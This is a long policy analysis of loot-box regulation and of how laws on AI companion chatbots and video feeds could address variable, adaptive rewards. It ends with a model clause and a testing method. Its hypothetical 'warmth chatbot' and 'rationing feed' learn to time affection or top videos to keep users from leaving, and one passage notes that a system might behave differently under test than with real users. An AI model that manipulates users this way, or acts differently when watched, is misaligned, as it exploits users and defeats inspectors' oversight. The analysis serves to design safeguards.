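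Some game items do have a cash price. Players of *Counter-Strike 2* can sell weapon designs, known as skins, or bet with them on outside websites. *Inside the Skins Gambling Surge*, by the law firm CMS, describes a market dominated by third-party platforms that were not originally meant for gambling and that regulators struggle to control. In February 2026 New York's attorney general sued Valve, the game's publisher, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. No federal or state statute in the US expressly classes loot boxes as gambling (Hoppe 2026, *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes*), so the state is relying on its general gambling law.

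Courts have disagreed about other parts of the test. In 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court overturned a €10 million penalty against Electronic Arts over the card packs in its *FIFA* football games, ruling that the packs were part of a larger game of skill and not a separate game of chance. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a US appeals court held that virtual casino chips were a "thing of value" under Washington state law because players needed them to keep playing, even though they couldn't cash them in. By that reasoning, a chatbot that sold a random number of extra messages might be more likely to count as gambling in Washington than one that sold a random picture.

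Most feeds and chatbots fit gambling law even less well than loot boxes do. The user usually spends time rather than money, and the reward is a good video or a warm reply, which nobody can resell. In Britain, playing a game of chance for a prize counts as gaming even if the player risks nothing, so redefining time as a stake wouldn't be enough. These products would still lack a prize worth money. A definition of "prize" wide enough to include an enjoyable video would also cover a good newspaper article. Gambling law is therefore a realistic tool mainly for AI products that sell chances, such as companion apps with paid card draws, and in many countries only if users can resell the cards.

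### Belgium's ban

Belgian gambling law covers a stake of any kind and a gain of any kind, so the prize doesn't have to be worth money. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal without a gambling licence, and threatened to have companies prosecuted. Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling them in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

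Belgium's loot box ban seems to have made little difference on iPhones. *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82% of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still made money from random purchases. Among games rated suitable for children of 12 and over, 80.2% did. Nobody had counted before the ban, so the study can't measure the change directly, but studies of other Western European countries also found loot boxes in about 80% of top games. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) attributes the lack of enforcement to the regulator's shortage of resources.

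Xiao argues that an unenforced ban does harm, because parents may relax, thinking the law protects their children, and companies that obey lose customers to companies that don't. Players could also easily get around the technical blocks some companies had installed, and the players most determined to do so are probably the heaviest spenders. Still, Xiao thinks the ban probably protected players of some well-known games and started a useful public debate.

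Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. In 2025 a Belgian court hearing a case against Apple referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that the parties soon settled. The settlement ended the chance of a ruling that other players could have used.

### Japan's ban on complete-the-set prizes

Japan banned one feature instead of the whole product. Around 2011, some Japanese games offered "complete gacha" (*gacha* means a random draw), in which a player who collected every item in a set through paid draws won a special prize. In May 2012 the Consumer Affairs Agency announced that this breached an existing ban on promotions that reward customers for matching sets of cards. The main mobile gaming companies dropped the feature within weeks.

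Complete-the-set prizes hide their cost well because progress is quick at first and then slows down. If a set has ten equally common cards, a player needs about 29 draws on average to collect them all. The first five cards take about 6.5 draws, and the other five take about 23. Someone with nine cards has only a 10% chance of getting the last one on each draw.

A narrow ban like Japan's is easy to check because an inspector can see whether a game rewards a complete set without estimating odds or opening boxes. But it left ordinary random draws legal, and companies kept building games around them. The evidence of compliance is also weaker than in Belgium, because it consists mainly of large companies' announcements. The same rule would fit a companion app that sold random cards and promised an exclusive scene to anyone who collected the full set.

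### Published odds in China and South Korea

Odds disclosure means publishing the chance of each possible random reward. Mainland China made it mandatory in 2017, Taiwan in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. In the EU, the European Commission and the Dutch and Italian consumer regulators have argued that existing consumer law requires it.

The table's counts of top-selling iPhone games with loot boxes come from Xiao and Park and from an earlier study of British games, *What are the odds?* Both studies call a disclosure reasonably prominent if the odds appear automatically on the purchase screen or if a button there mentions probabilities.

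| Country and year | Basis of the duty | Games that publish any odds | Games with prominent odds on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Specific law | 95.6% | 12.1% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Specific law | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| UK, 2021 | Industry rules | 64.0% | 6.7% |
| Netherlands, 2024 | General consumer law | 34.9% | No comparable figure |

Companies published odds more often where a specific law required it, but in all three countries with figures, the odds were hard to find for most games. In China, only 17 of 91 games (18.7%) had prominent odds, even counting official websites as well as the games themselves. The counts come from different years and the best-selling games change, so small differences between countries mean little.

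The figures for publishing any odds also overstate compliance, because the Korean study checked only the first loot box it found in each game. Researchers who checked more loot boxes per game in China and Britain found that games often published odds for the main loot box but not for others.

South Korea's duty to disclose loot box odds took effect on 22 March 2024, and Xiao and Park began checking the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games that day. They found loot boxes in 90 games and odds in 76 of those. Only two showed the odds automatically. In one football game, the button for the odds led to an error page. Another game told players to look up the odds on an outside forum, which required a Korean identity check for full access. A third provided pages of numbered links. Players had to open some of them one by one to find the right box, and the box Xiao and Park were checking was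 missing.

Korean law requires games to publish the odds of getting each individual item, and 54 of the 90 games did. Some of the others published only the odds for a category such as "legendary". If a box has a 1% chance of containing a legendary item, and there are 20 equally likely legendary items, the one a player wants appears on average once in 2,000 boxes. A player who sees only the category odds could easily expect it after 100.

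### The Nexon case

A company can also use odds that differ from the ones it published or let players assume. In January 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon 11.6 billion won, about $8.9 million at the time, over random items in *MapleStory* and another game. NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026) reports the commission's central finding that Nexon had changed odds to players' disadvantage without properly telling them.

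The *MapleStory* items, called cubes, gave random new properties to a player's equipment. According to the regulator, Nexon made some of the most wanted combinations of properties impossible in 2011, and players kept buying cubes to get them until 2021. Nexon also gradually lowered the chance that one kind of cube would raise an item to the top grade, from 1.8% to 1%, so the average number of cubes needed rose from about 56 to 100.

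Players would have had trouble proving either change from their own results. By the formula used earlier for comparing two reward rates, they would need about 3,400 tries before the change and as many after it to detect a drop from 1.8% to 1%. An impossible combination is even harder to expose if players expect it to be rare. To be 95% confident that its chance is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Investigators had an easier way to check because they obtained Nexon's internal documents, as Xiao and Park describe.

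Nexon has challenged the penalty in court, arguing that the fine punishes it retroactively because publishing odds was not a legal duty at the time. The Fair Trade Commission relied on an older law against luring online customers by deception. The Seoul High Court had postponed its verdict three times by July 2026. It then reopened the case instead of ruling in September, and scheduled another hearing for 28 October, according to *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로* (정, 2026).

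The dispute suggests that general law may not reliably cover hidden odds. Nexon would have had less to argue about under a duty that clearly applied to every change in the odds. South Korea has also made private claims easier. Since August 2025, courts have been able to award players up to three times their losses for deliberate breaches of the disclosure duty, and the company has to prove that it was not at fault. Shifting the burden of proof to the company makes sense when only the company holds the logs.

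### Age limits

Several countries have focused their rules on children. Since September 2024, Australia has rated newly classified games with paid random items at least M, which means they are not recommended for children under 15. The rating is advisory, so shops can still sell these games to younger children.

PEGI, the rating system used in most of Europe, has set a slightly higher age. Since June 2026 it has given a rating of 16 to newly submitted games with paid random items, as Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) explains. In October the British body that administers PEGI ratings began raising the ratings of existing digital-only games from 3, 7 or 12. The change could be large for mobile games. Xiao and Park cite research in which more than 90% of iPhone and Android games with loot boxes were rated suitable for children of 12 and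 over.

Since March 2026, Brazil has banned loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also ban selling loot boxes to under-18s, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026).

These rules are too new for anyone to have shown whether children spend less. Their weak point is that they rely on knowing who is playing, and a child can enter a false birthday or use a parent's account. Age limits also leave adults as exposed as before. Brazil's ban at least changes the product for everyone who plays a children's game, whereas a rating only works if parents notice it and act.

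### US consumer law and *Genshin Impact*

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated loot boxes as a deception issue. In January 2025 it announced a settlement with the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, a free game with random draws for new characters. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and true cost of the best prizes. Players had to buy one virtual currency and exchange it for others, which made it hard to see what a draw cost. The FTC also accused the company of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent.

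The company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. It must also publish the odds and exchange rates and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. These duties are detailed, but they bind only that company. According to Xiao and Park, it was the only company against which the US had enforced consumer law over loot boxes.

The game also shows why a single percentage may not describe a loot box. Its rules for ordinary character draws gave a 0.6% chance of a top-grade prize on each draw, guaranteed one by the 90th, and stated an overall rate of 1.6% with the guarantee included. If the chance had stayed at 0.6% until the 90th draw, a player would have needed about 70 draws on average to get one, an overall rate of 1.4%. The published 1.6% means one prize in about 62 draws, so the chance must have risen before the 90th, but the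 figures don't show when.

Players call such a guarantee a pity timer, and the term in the Korean rules is "ceiling". The guarantee protects people from the worst runs of bad luck, but it also gives anyone who has already paid for 70 failures a good reason to continue. The belief that a prize is due, which is a fallacy on an ordinary slot machine, is correct here. British online casino rules would not allow a game to raise the odds after losses in this way. In South Korea, 47 of the 90 games with loot boxes disclosed a ceiling, but only 12 of them listed all the items the ceiling could produce and their odds, as the official guidance requires.

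### Self-regulation in Britain

After deciding that loot boxes were not gambling, the British government called for "industry-led solutions" in its *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes*. In July 2023, the trade body Ukie published 11 principles. 5Rights Foundation's *Research reveals "non-existent" enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes* quotes three of them: companies should stop under-18s from getting loot boxes without a parent's knowledge or consent, tell people that a game has loot boxes before they download it, and "give clear probability disclosures".

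Compliance improved from a very low level. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* found that 8 of 83 top iPhone games with loot boxes mentioned them in their App Store listings in January 2024, and 19 of 81 in July. Customers had to tap "more" and look through the game's description to find every one of these mentions. Only 7 of the 81 games published odds consistently, and 5Rights reports that the researchers saw no effective check for parental consent.

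On 4 December 2026 the government published its own research and agreed that the protections had not been fully effective. PUBLIC, a consultancy, did the work with the University of York between September 2024 and April 2025. Researchers played 20 popular games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13, eight of them on mobile phones. Only two of the eight mobile games published odds for every loot box the researchers found. In five, they found no way to ask for a refund within the game. Google's app store flagged random purchases for six of the eight, and Apple's for four.

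DCMS's headline figure, that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes, comes from a survey of 2,493 pupils aged 11 to 17. According to Indie Tooling, the 1,127 children behind the figure said they had spent money in the past year on loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency (virtual money that games sell). Children can use premium currency for things that involve no chance, so the share who bought loot boxes may be lower. The schools were also a convenience sample, not a random selection.

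In a separate survey of 2,331 parents, about a third had never heard of loot boxes or premium currency. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) notes that far fewer parents reported that their children bought such items than children reported doing so. The two surveys covered different families, which may explain some of the gap. Parental consent offers little protection if the parent doesn't know what a loot box is. Parents were more aware of the controls, and 83.8% knew of some way to require an adult's approval for spending.

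The government responded with a four-point plan for stronger age checks, better awareness of the risks, clearer information and regular reporting. Ukie, the industry's trade body, will lead it, so the industry is still regulating itself, though with more outside pressure. The industry's action plan is due in late January 2027, and ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*).

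### Do published odds change what people spend?

Governments adopted odds disclosure without testing it first, and the evidence since then is poor. Xiao and Park found no study that measured whether the legal duty reduces harm, or even whether players understand the published odds. The closest evidence is a survey of Chinese players. Most of those who had seen the odds said their spending had not changed, about 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said more.

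Those shares can't show what happened to total spending. Suppose that among 100 players, 20 who each spend $10 a month cut that by half, while 10 who each spend $100 a month increase it by a fifth. Twice as many players have cut their spending as have raised it, yet total monthly spending has risen by $100. People are also poor judges of what changed their own behaviour. An experiment that randomly showed or hid the odds and recorded actual purchases would provide far better evidence, and a games company could run one in a week.

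Probability weighting gives a reason to expect that disclosing the odds will have a small effect. Suppose a player thinks the chance of getting a rare item is 5%, and the game then reveals that it is 1%. Tversky and Kahneman's median curve weights a 5% chance as about 13% and a 1% chance as about 5.5%. The disclosure therefore lowers the player's estimate by 80% but its weight in the decision by only 58%.

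Disclosure could also lead some experienced players to spend more, since people tend to take more long shots when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. A player who has opened 50 boxes without a rare item may have almost stopped expecting one, and a notice giving the chance as 1% could make one seem more likely again. This might partly explain why some Chinese players said they spent more, though the survey did not test it.

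Wording the odds differently might help. BBC News' *Loot boxes linked to problem gambling in new research* describes a call for games to show the average cost of getting a rare item. A price is probably easier to compare with a budget than a percentage is. If a $2 box has a 1% chance of containing the item, the average cost is $200. Even this figure understates the risk, because a player who wants a 90% chance of getting the item needs 230 boxes, which cost $460. Research on casino games has shown that wording affects understanding, but not yet that people who understand more spend less.

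Published odds are still useful because they give regulators and players a figure to check the actual odds against, and they make it easier to punish a company that lies. Rule makers should want disclosure mainly for that reason and should not count on it to reduce spending.

### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, confirmed this link, according to *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*. One of them, by Garea and colleagues in 2021, found a correlation of 0.26, which means that differences in gambling problems account statistically for about 7% of the differences in loot box spending. That link is too weak to identify a problem gambler from their purchases alone, but it is strong for research of this kind. One early survey of more than 7,000 gamers suggested that problem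 gambling was more closely linked to loot box spending than to alcohol dependency, according to the University of York. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, and *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* itself found only weak links in China.

Researchers disagree about why buying loot boxes correlates with gambling problems. Loot boxes may lead players to gambling by teaching them to enjoy paying for chance, or people who already have gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes. A trait such as impulsiveness could also lead to both. Some respondents may be thinking of loot boxes when they answer questions about their gambling, which would inflate the correlation.

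Studies that follow people over time give some support to the gateway account. Xiao and Park cite several in which young people who bought loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling, and spent more on it, six months later. That order doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a child drawn to risk may buy loot boxes at 13 and start betting at 18 only because loot boxes are available earlier.

Some evidence also supports the outlet account. In 2019 David Zendle asked 112 players of *Heroes of the Storm* how much they had spent before and after the game removed paid loot boxes. Problem gamblers reported a larger drop in spending than other players. The sample was small and the players answered from memory, but the result suggests that the loot boxes themselves, not just the game, had attracted problem gamblers' money.

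A regulator can act before this dispute is settled, because loot boxes would either be creating gambling problems or making money from people who already have them. James Close, who worked on the research that BBC News reported, said that at-risk people contribute a disproportionate share of loot box revenue. The cause matters more when choosing a rule. Age limits make most sense if loot boxes are a gateway to gambling, while spending caps and self-exclusion would do more for adults who already gamble too much.

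### Why companies escape the rules

South Korea has the most active enforcement and the best records of how companies avoid a duty to disclose odds. The easiest way is to put the odds where players are unlikely to find them. Xiao and Park propose a stricter standard, under which players should see the odds automatically or reach them with a single tap on a clearly labelled button. Only 20 of the 76 Korean games that published odds met it. In 43 of the others, the button was marked only with a symbol such as a question mark, so the company could largely fix the problem by relabelling it. A rule that specifies the screen, the label and the number of taps leaves less room for avoidance than one that only requires disclosure.

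Checking whether the odds are true is harder. In the first 100 days of the Korean law, 49% of players' complaints to the Game Rating and Administration Committee, which enforces it, alleged that a company had manipulated its odds, and another 37% were about missing odds. An official can find a missing notice in minutes, but the Nexon case shows that a few hours of play can reveal little about whether published odds are false. Players who have opened thousands of boxes can tell a regulator which odds to investigate, and the regulator can then use the company's code and logs to determine whether they are false.

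In those 100 days, the committee examined 1,255 cases and requested 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. About 60% of the requests concerned overseas companies. The culture ministry issued formal orders in five cases, all against companies abroad, and none of the companies had complied by the end of the period. The law sets no penalty for failing to publish odds, only for defying an order. The maximum penalties are a fine of 20 million won (about $14,500) and two years in prison, but prison sentences are hard to impose on managers in another country.

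The regulator's main leverage over foreign companies therefore comes from the app stores. It can ask Apple and Google to remove a game from sale in South Korea, although players then lose access to things they have paid for. In July 2026 the committee warned players about an overseas game whose publisher had not disclosed its odds (문, 2026, *게임위, 확률형 아이템 표시의무 위반 해외 게임 적발*). If the publisher ignored a public notice, the authorities would restrict the game's distribution. A short-lived game can make its money and close before this process is complete. Small companion apps run from abroad could exploit the same delay.

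Companies can also redesign a purchase so that it falls outside the definition. Korean guidance exempts rewards from a dungeon, a challenge inside a game, if players can enter free a limited number of times and pay only for extra entries. Officials treat the paid entry ticket as a non-random purchase, even though people buy it for the random rewards inside. Xiao and Park call this illogical, since the same officials require companies to disclose the odds for boxes that players buy with virtual currency. The exemption also favours the more confusing design. In three games in their sample, players paid for "energy", which they then used to get random results.

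The companies behind *Diablo Immortal* took a stricter view of a similar design and kept the game out of Belgium and the Netherlands, apparently because they feared the design would count as selling loot boxes. A companion app could easily copy the Korean entry ticket by selling extra messages at a fixed price, letting the conversation produce random cards, and then arguing that it had sold only messages. To close that gap, a disclosure duty has to cover every random reward that users can get more of by paying, whatever the company calls what it sells.

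## How to write a rule for AI products

Because few AI products fit gambling law, some legislators have started to write separate rules. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). From 1 January 2027, Colorado's law will bar chatbot companies from giving minors certain unpredictable rewards. California considered a much broader ban in 2025 and dropped it.

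Small differences in wording decide which products such a rule reaches. Three imaginary products make the differences easier to see.

- The badge chatbot is a companion app that has a 5% chance of awarding a badge after each message. Every user has the same odds. A product manager chose this design so that people would send more messages.
- The warmth chatbot gives no badges. Training on session length has taught it to reply coolly for a while and then warmly when the user seems about to leave. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.
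- The rationing feed is a video app trained on viewing time. It has learned to hold back some of the videos it scores highest for a user and to play one when that user is likely to close the app.

Nobody has documented the warmth chatbot or the rationing feed in a real product, but a rule should cover them if they appear.

### What counts as a reward

California's Senate Bill 243 started with the broadest wording. Its March 2025 draft, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". It did not define "rewards". A badge would clearly have counted, but a court would have had to decide whether a burst of affection did.

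Colorado chose a narrower phrase, "points or similar rewards". It appears in the bill as introduced in February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), and in the signed act. When a general term follows a specific one, American courts often limit it to things of the same kind, and a warm reply isn't much like a point. The state attorney general's proposed rules explaining the act, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give as examples leaderboards, badges, login streaks, prize wheels, trivia games, and extra features that users unlock by spending more time. The list is not exhaustive, but companies design all of these features on purpose, and none of them resembles the tone of a reply.

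A drafter who wants to cover affection and content has to specify how to measure them. One option is to use the company's own scores. A feed scores each video before choosing one, and Chai's system did the same with draft replies. The rule could define a reward as any video or reply that scores well above the usual score for that user. The company could then hardly argue that the reward can't be measured, because its software already measures it. Some systems produce no separate score, so the rule would also need a fallback, such as ratings by a sample of users.

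### Whether the reward must be unpredictable

California's draft named two kinds of unpredictability, which correspond to variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. Colorado's act mentions only the first, "unpredictable intervals". In ordinary English, that probably covers the badge chatbot too, since a badge that comes after a random number of messages also comes at a random time. But a defence lawyer could use the omission to argue otherwise, and a drafter can avoid this by including both kinds.

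The rule should also specify who must be unable to predict the reward. A badge for every twentieth message is regular, but users who haven't been told the pattern can't foresee the first few badges. A clearer test would treat a reward as unpredictable if the product does not tell users beforehand exactly what earns it. That test would also cover a hidden affection score.

Under either version, the badge chatbot's maker could comply by awarding a badge on every twentieth message and showing a progress bar. Users would get as many badges as before and might send as many messages, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues steered people well with a regular pattern. A ban on unpredictability removes the resemblance to a slot machine, which may be worth doing, but it may not reduce use.

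Colorado's law restricts rewards only when their timing is unpredictable, but several descriptions of the law omit this condition. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), refers only to points or rewards that encourage engagement. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a duty to "not incentivize minors to increase engagement". Healthier Colorado (2026), which welcomed the law, told the public that companies can't use streaks or badges to intentionally increase minors' engagement. A parent could reasonably conclude from any of these that streaks are now illegal in chatbots for children. The attorney general's list does include login streaks, but the act still applies only if the timing is unpredictable, and a streak that earns a reward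 every seventh day is predictable.

Legislators who want a rule to cover streaks should drop the requirement that rewards be random. The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal reintroduced in May 2025, covers both regular and random rewards for time spent on a platform. But such wording also covers a reading app that gives a child a star for every chapter.

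### Intent, effect or foreseeable effect

Colorado's clause applies only when a company provides rewards "with the intent to encourage increased engagement". For the badge chatbot, one message from the product manager might be enough to prove that intent. The warmth chatbot's makers had no such intent, so a search of their files would find no evidence of it. An intent test also gives companies a reason not to measure the effects of their rewards, since the records could be used against them.

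The proposed Colorado rules soften the act's intent test by letting the attorney general's office consider whether a reward lengthens a minor's sessions or brings the minor back more often "through variable reinforcement". Evidence of these effects could only help to prove intent, because a regulation can't remove a condition the legislature put in the act. The proposed rules may have changed since August. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and accepted comments until at least 26 October.

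Another part of the Colorado act comes closer to covering learned behaviour. The introduced bill required companies to take reasonable measures against a chatbot "generating a statement that simulates emotional dependence". By April, the Colorado General Assembly had changed this to "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence", and the signed act kept the change. Engineers use "optimizing" to describe training, and this clause doesn't mention intent. It could apply to the warmth chatbot if its warm replies included lines such as "I exist solely for you". A chatbot that only became kinder and funnier as the user prepared to leave might not be simulating dependence.

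The proposed rules for this clause include another open-ended list of behaviours that companies should test for, such as using loneliness, guilt or abandonment to keep a minor talking. But the list does not name the "one more thing" hint from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Users hardly resented that hint, so they are unlikely to report it to a regulator.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Neither ban requires intent. Both apply where a system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, provided the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave an example close to adaptive odds: a game that uses AI to analyse how individual children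 behave and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. The Commission also accepted that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

That makes the AI Act the best existing fit for the warmth chatbot, though the guidelines aren't binding and significant harm is hard to prove. The Commission's example is a game designed to be addictive that affects children's health and schooling. The rationing feed might keep each viewer watching for ten extra minutes a night. A regulator would struggle to call that significant harm to any one adult, although the Act also counts harm to groups.

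Connecticut uses foreseeability instead. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This is very strict for a language model, which can produce almost any text occasionally. If a chatbot sends minors 10 million replies a day and one in 100,000 is forbidden, it sends 100 forbidden replies a day. A company could foresee these replies without being able to prevent them all.

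A workable middle course would hold a company responsible for any effect that it found, or would have found by running a specified test. A company could not escape responsibility by skipping the test, and one that ran it and passed would know that it was responsible only for effects it had found by other means.

A rule on adaptive odds should also count violations by affected user, or by day the system was in use. Colorado's introduced bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. In April the House amended the bill to raise this to $5,000 and count each unlawful output separately. Counting outputs works for sexually explicit messages but not for a reward schedule, because no single warm reply is unlawful and the pattern exists only across many replies.

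### Minors or everyone

All but New York's and Rhode Island's of the 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare give minors extra protection. New York's law and A6767, a 2025 bill with a similar aim, concentrate on disclosure and on how a chatbot should respond to a user in crisis. California's dropped clause on rewards would have protected adults too, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to that in particular. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the group argued that it was unclear whether chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify stopping "all users, especially adults" from having this experience.

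A rule for minors is easier to pass and to defend in court, but companies have to know which users are minors. Colorado requires them to estimate age by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Under the proposed rules, asking users for their age would not be enough, and a company could not treat an inconclusive check as proof that someone is an adult. If an app has 100,000 minors among its users and its method identifies 90% of them, the other 10,000 would still get the adult version.

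Age is also only a rough guide to who is at risk, because a lonely pensioner may have as few alternatives to the product as a bored teenager. The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities does not mention loneliness or a history of problem gambling.

A drafter can write separate bans for different features. Points, badges and prize draws are harmless fun for many adults, so a ban on them could cover minors only. Offering a reward when the product predicts that the user is about to leave has no obvious benefit for anyone, so a ban on it could cover all users and would need no age check.

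### Ban, disclosure, off switch or a limit on training

A ban suits features that a company builds deliberately and can remove quickly, such as the badge chatbot's draw. A ban on "addictive" or "manipulative" replies is harder to follow because the company can't remove them by deleting a line of code.

Odds disclosure also suits the badge chatbot, which could state that each message has a 5% chance of earning a badge. Judging by the loot box evidence, the benefit would probably be small. For the warmth chatbot, a published figure could be true and still mislead. Suppose the user seems about to leave before one in five of its replies, and 70% of those replies are warm, compared with 20% of the rest. The company could truthfully report that 30% of replies are warm, but users would not learn that warm replies are more likely when they seem about to leave.

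Several laws include off switches. The EU requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and the Kids Online Safety Act would let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Users must know the switch exists, find it, and want to use it when the product appeals to them most. Many won't, and those who do may be the ones who already control their use well. Prompting gamblers to set deposit limits made little difference to their losses in the Nordic trial. Turning off personalisation can also make a feed duller. People can't turn off the warmth chatbot's behaviour separately, because no one has identified it as a feature.

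Defaults would relieve users of most of this burden. The Kids Online Safety Act would by default limit rewards for time spent when the user is a minor. Colorado's proposed rules would turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions by default for minors. The purpose is privacy, but with memory off, the chatbot also couldn't adjust its rewards based on earlier sessions, though it could still adapt within a conversation.

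Some rules apply earlier, to what the company trains the system to do. Since March 2022, China has barred companies from setting up recommendation algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used software to predict or steer investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in it and "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough. An obvious target would have been a trading app that trained the software behind its home screen to increase trades, and so the app's own income.

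The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Critics had complained that its definition of technology was wide enough to cover a simple spreadsheet. A rule for AI products could avoid that by applying only to systems that learn from users' behaviour.

A more basic weakness of limiting the training target is that companies can choose another target with a similar effect. If a law banned training on session length, a company could train on return visits or on users' approval, which encourages flattery. Lawmakers would do better to require companies to record what they train for and disclose it to regulators, and to judge the product by what it does.

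### Which texts reach which product

The table shows how the main texts apply to the three products. The legislation has all passed except the Californian clause, which was dropped, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which is still a bill in the form described here. The last row covers the model clause set out below.

| Text | Badge chatbot | Warmth chatbot | Rationing feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's dropped clause on rewards | Yes | Yes, if warmth is a "reward" | No |
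| Colorado's clause on rewards | For minors, if intent is proved | Unlikely | No |
| Colorado's clause on emotional dependence | No | For minors, depending on what it writes | No |
| California's law on addictive feeds | No | No | For minors without parental consent |
| EU AI Act | Unlikely | Possible, if significant harm is likely | Possible, if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only on a very large service | Only on a very large service | On very large platforms |
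| Kids Online Safety Act | For minors, limited by default | Unclear | For minors, with an opt-out |
| Model clause | No | Yes | Yes |

The Colorado act covers only conversational AI, so it doesn't apply to the rationing feed. It also exempts video game chatbots that talk only about the game. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added an exemption for features inside other software that aren't designed for companionship, but it excluded features of social media platforms. A social media company therefore can't use that exemption for a chatbot beside its feed.

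California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976 of 2024, requires a parent's consent before a minor can see a feed that selects or ranks media from other users using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with some exceptions. This covers the rationing feed, but it would also cover a feed that always played its best videos first, so the law gives companies no reason to stop rationing for adults or for minors whose parents agree.

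The loot box ban in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to the badge chatbot only if users paid for their chances.

### A model clause against adaptive odds

None of these texts deals directly with rewards timed to keep a particular person from leaving. The following clause would.

1. An operator must not change how often, how soon or how generously its product rewards a user because of information suggesting that the user is about to stop, will find it hard to stop, or will spend more.
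2. A reward is any point, badge or prize, and any reply or item that scores above a set level. The operator must set that level before testing, so that about one reply or item in ten exceeds it. If the system gives no scores, ratings by a sample of users decide.
3. An operator breaches this clause, whatever it intended, if changing only the information described in paragraph 1 changes the frequency, timing or average size of rewards by more than the regulator's limit.
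4. An operator may use the same information to help a user stop.
5. An operator must test for breaches before release and after each retraining, keep the results and its reward logs for a year, and let the regulator repeat the test.

Paragraph 1 allows ordinary personalisation. A feed can learn that someone likes chess and show them more chess videos, but it must not hold back the best one until that person is likely to close the app. The paragraph also leaves out distress, because a chatbot should be free to answer an upset user kindly. A chatbot still fails the test in paragraph 3 if it is kinder to an upset user who mentions leaving than to an equally upset user who doesn't.

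The company could try to comply by no longer giving the software that chooses rewards a prediction of who will leave. That may not be enough, since a neural network can infer who will leave from a series of short sessions. A feed could comply more simply by playing its highest-scoring videos first and spacing them only by a fixed rule for variety that ignores when users leave. The makers of the warmth chatbot would probably have to change its training, for example by scoring each reply on how useful it was and giving no credit for the messages that follow.

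To test the feed, engineers would take several thousand recorded histories and make two versions of each. Both would contain the same likes and skips, but one would show a user who usually leaves after ten minutes and the other a user who stays for an hour. They would then run the system on both versions at the same point in a session and count the rewards.

Suppose the regulator's limit is 2 percentage points, the engineers use 3,900 histories for each version, and the reward rate is 10% for users who seem likely to stay. If the rate for users who seem likely to leave is 14%, the difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4. The product fails because even the lowest plausible difference, 2.6 points, is above the limit. If the rate for those users is 10.5%, the product passes because the highest plausible difference is a little under 2 points. If it is 11%, the true difference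 could be above or below the limit, and the company would have to test more histories before it could claim to comply.

The same test for the warmth chatbot needs 7,800 replies. At one cent each, they would cost $78, plus the cost of checking the scores. An automatic test of this size could run after every nightly retraining. Colorado's proposed rules count it in a company's favour if it checked that its safeguards still worked after a model update.

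An inspector would repeat the test with histories the company had not seen. The inspector would also compare the results with the logs, because a system might behave differently in a test than with real users. If the logs showed good videos clustering just before predicted exits but the test showed nothing, the inspector would have reason to suspect the test. An inspector without internal access could approximate the test with paired accounts.

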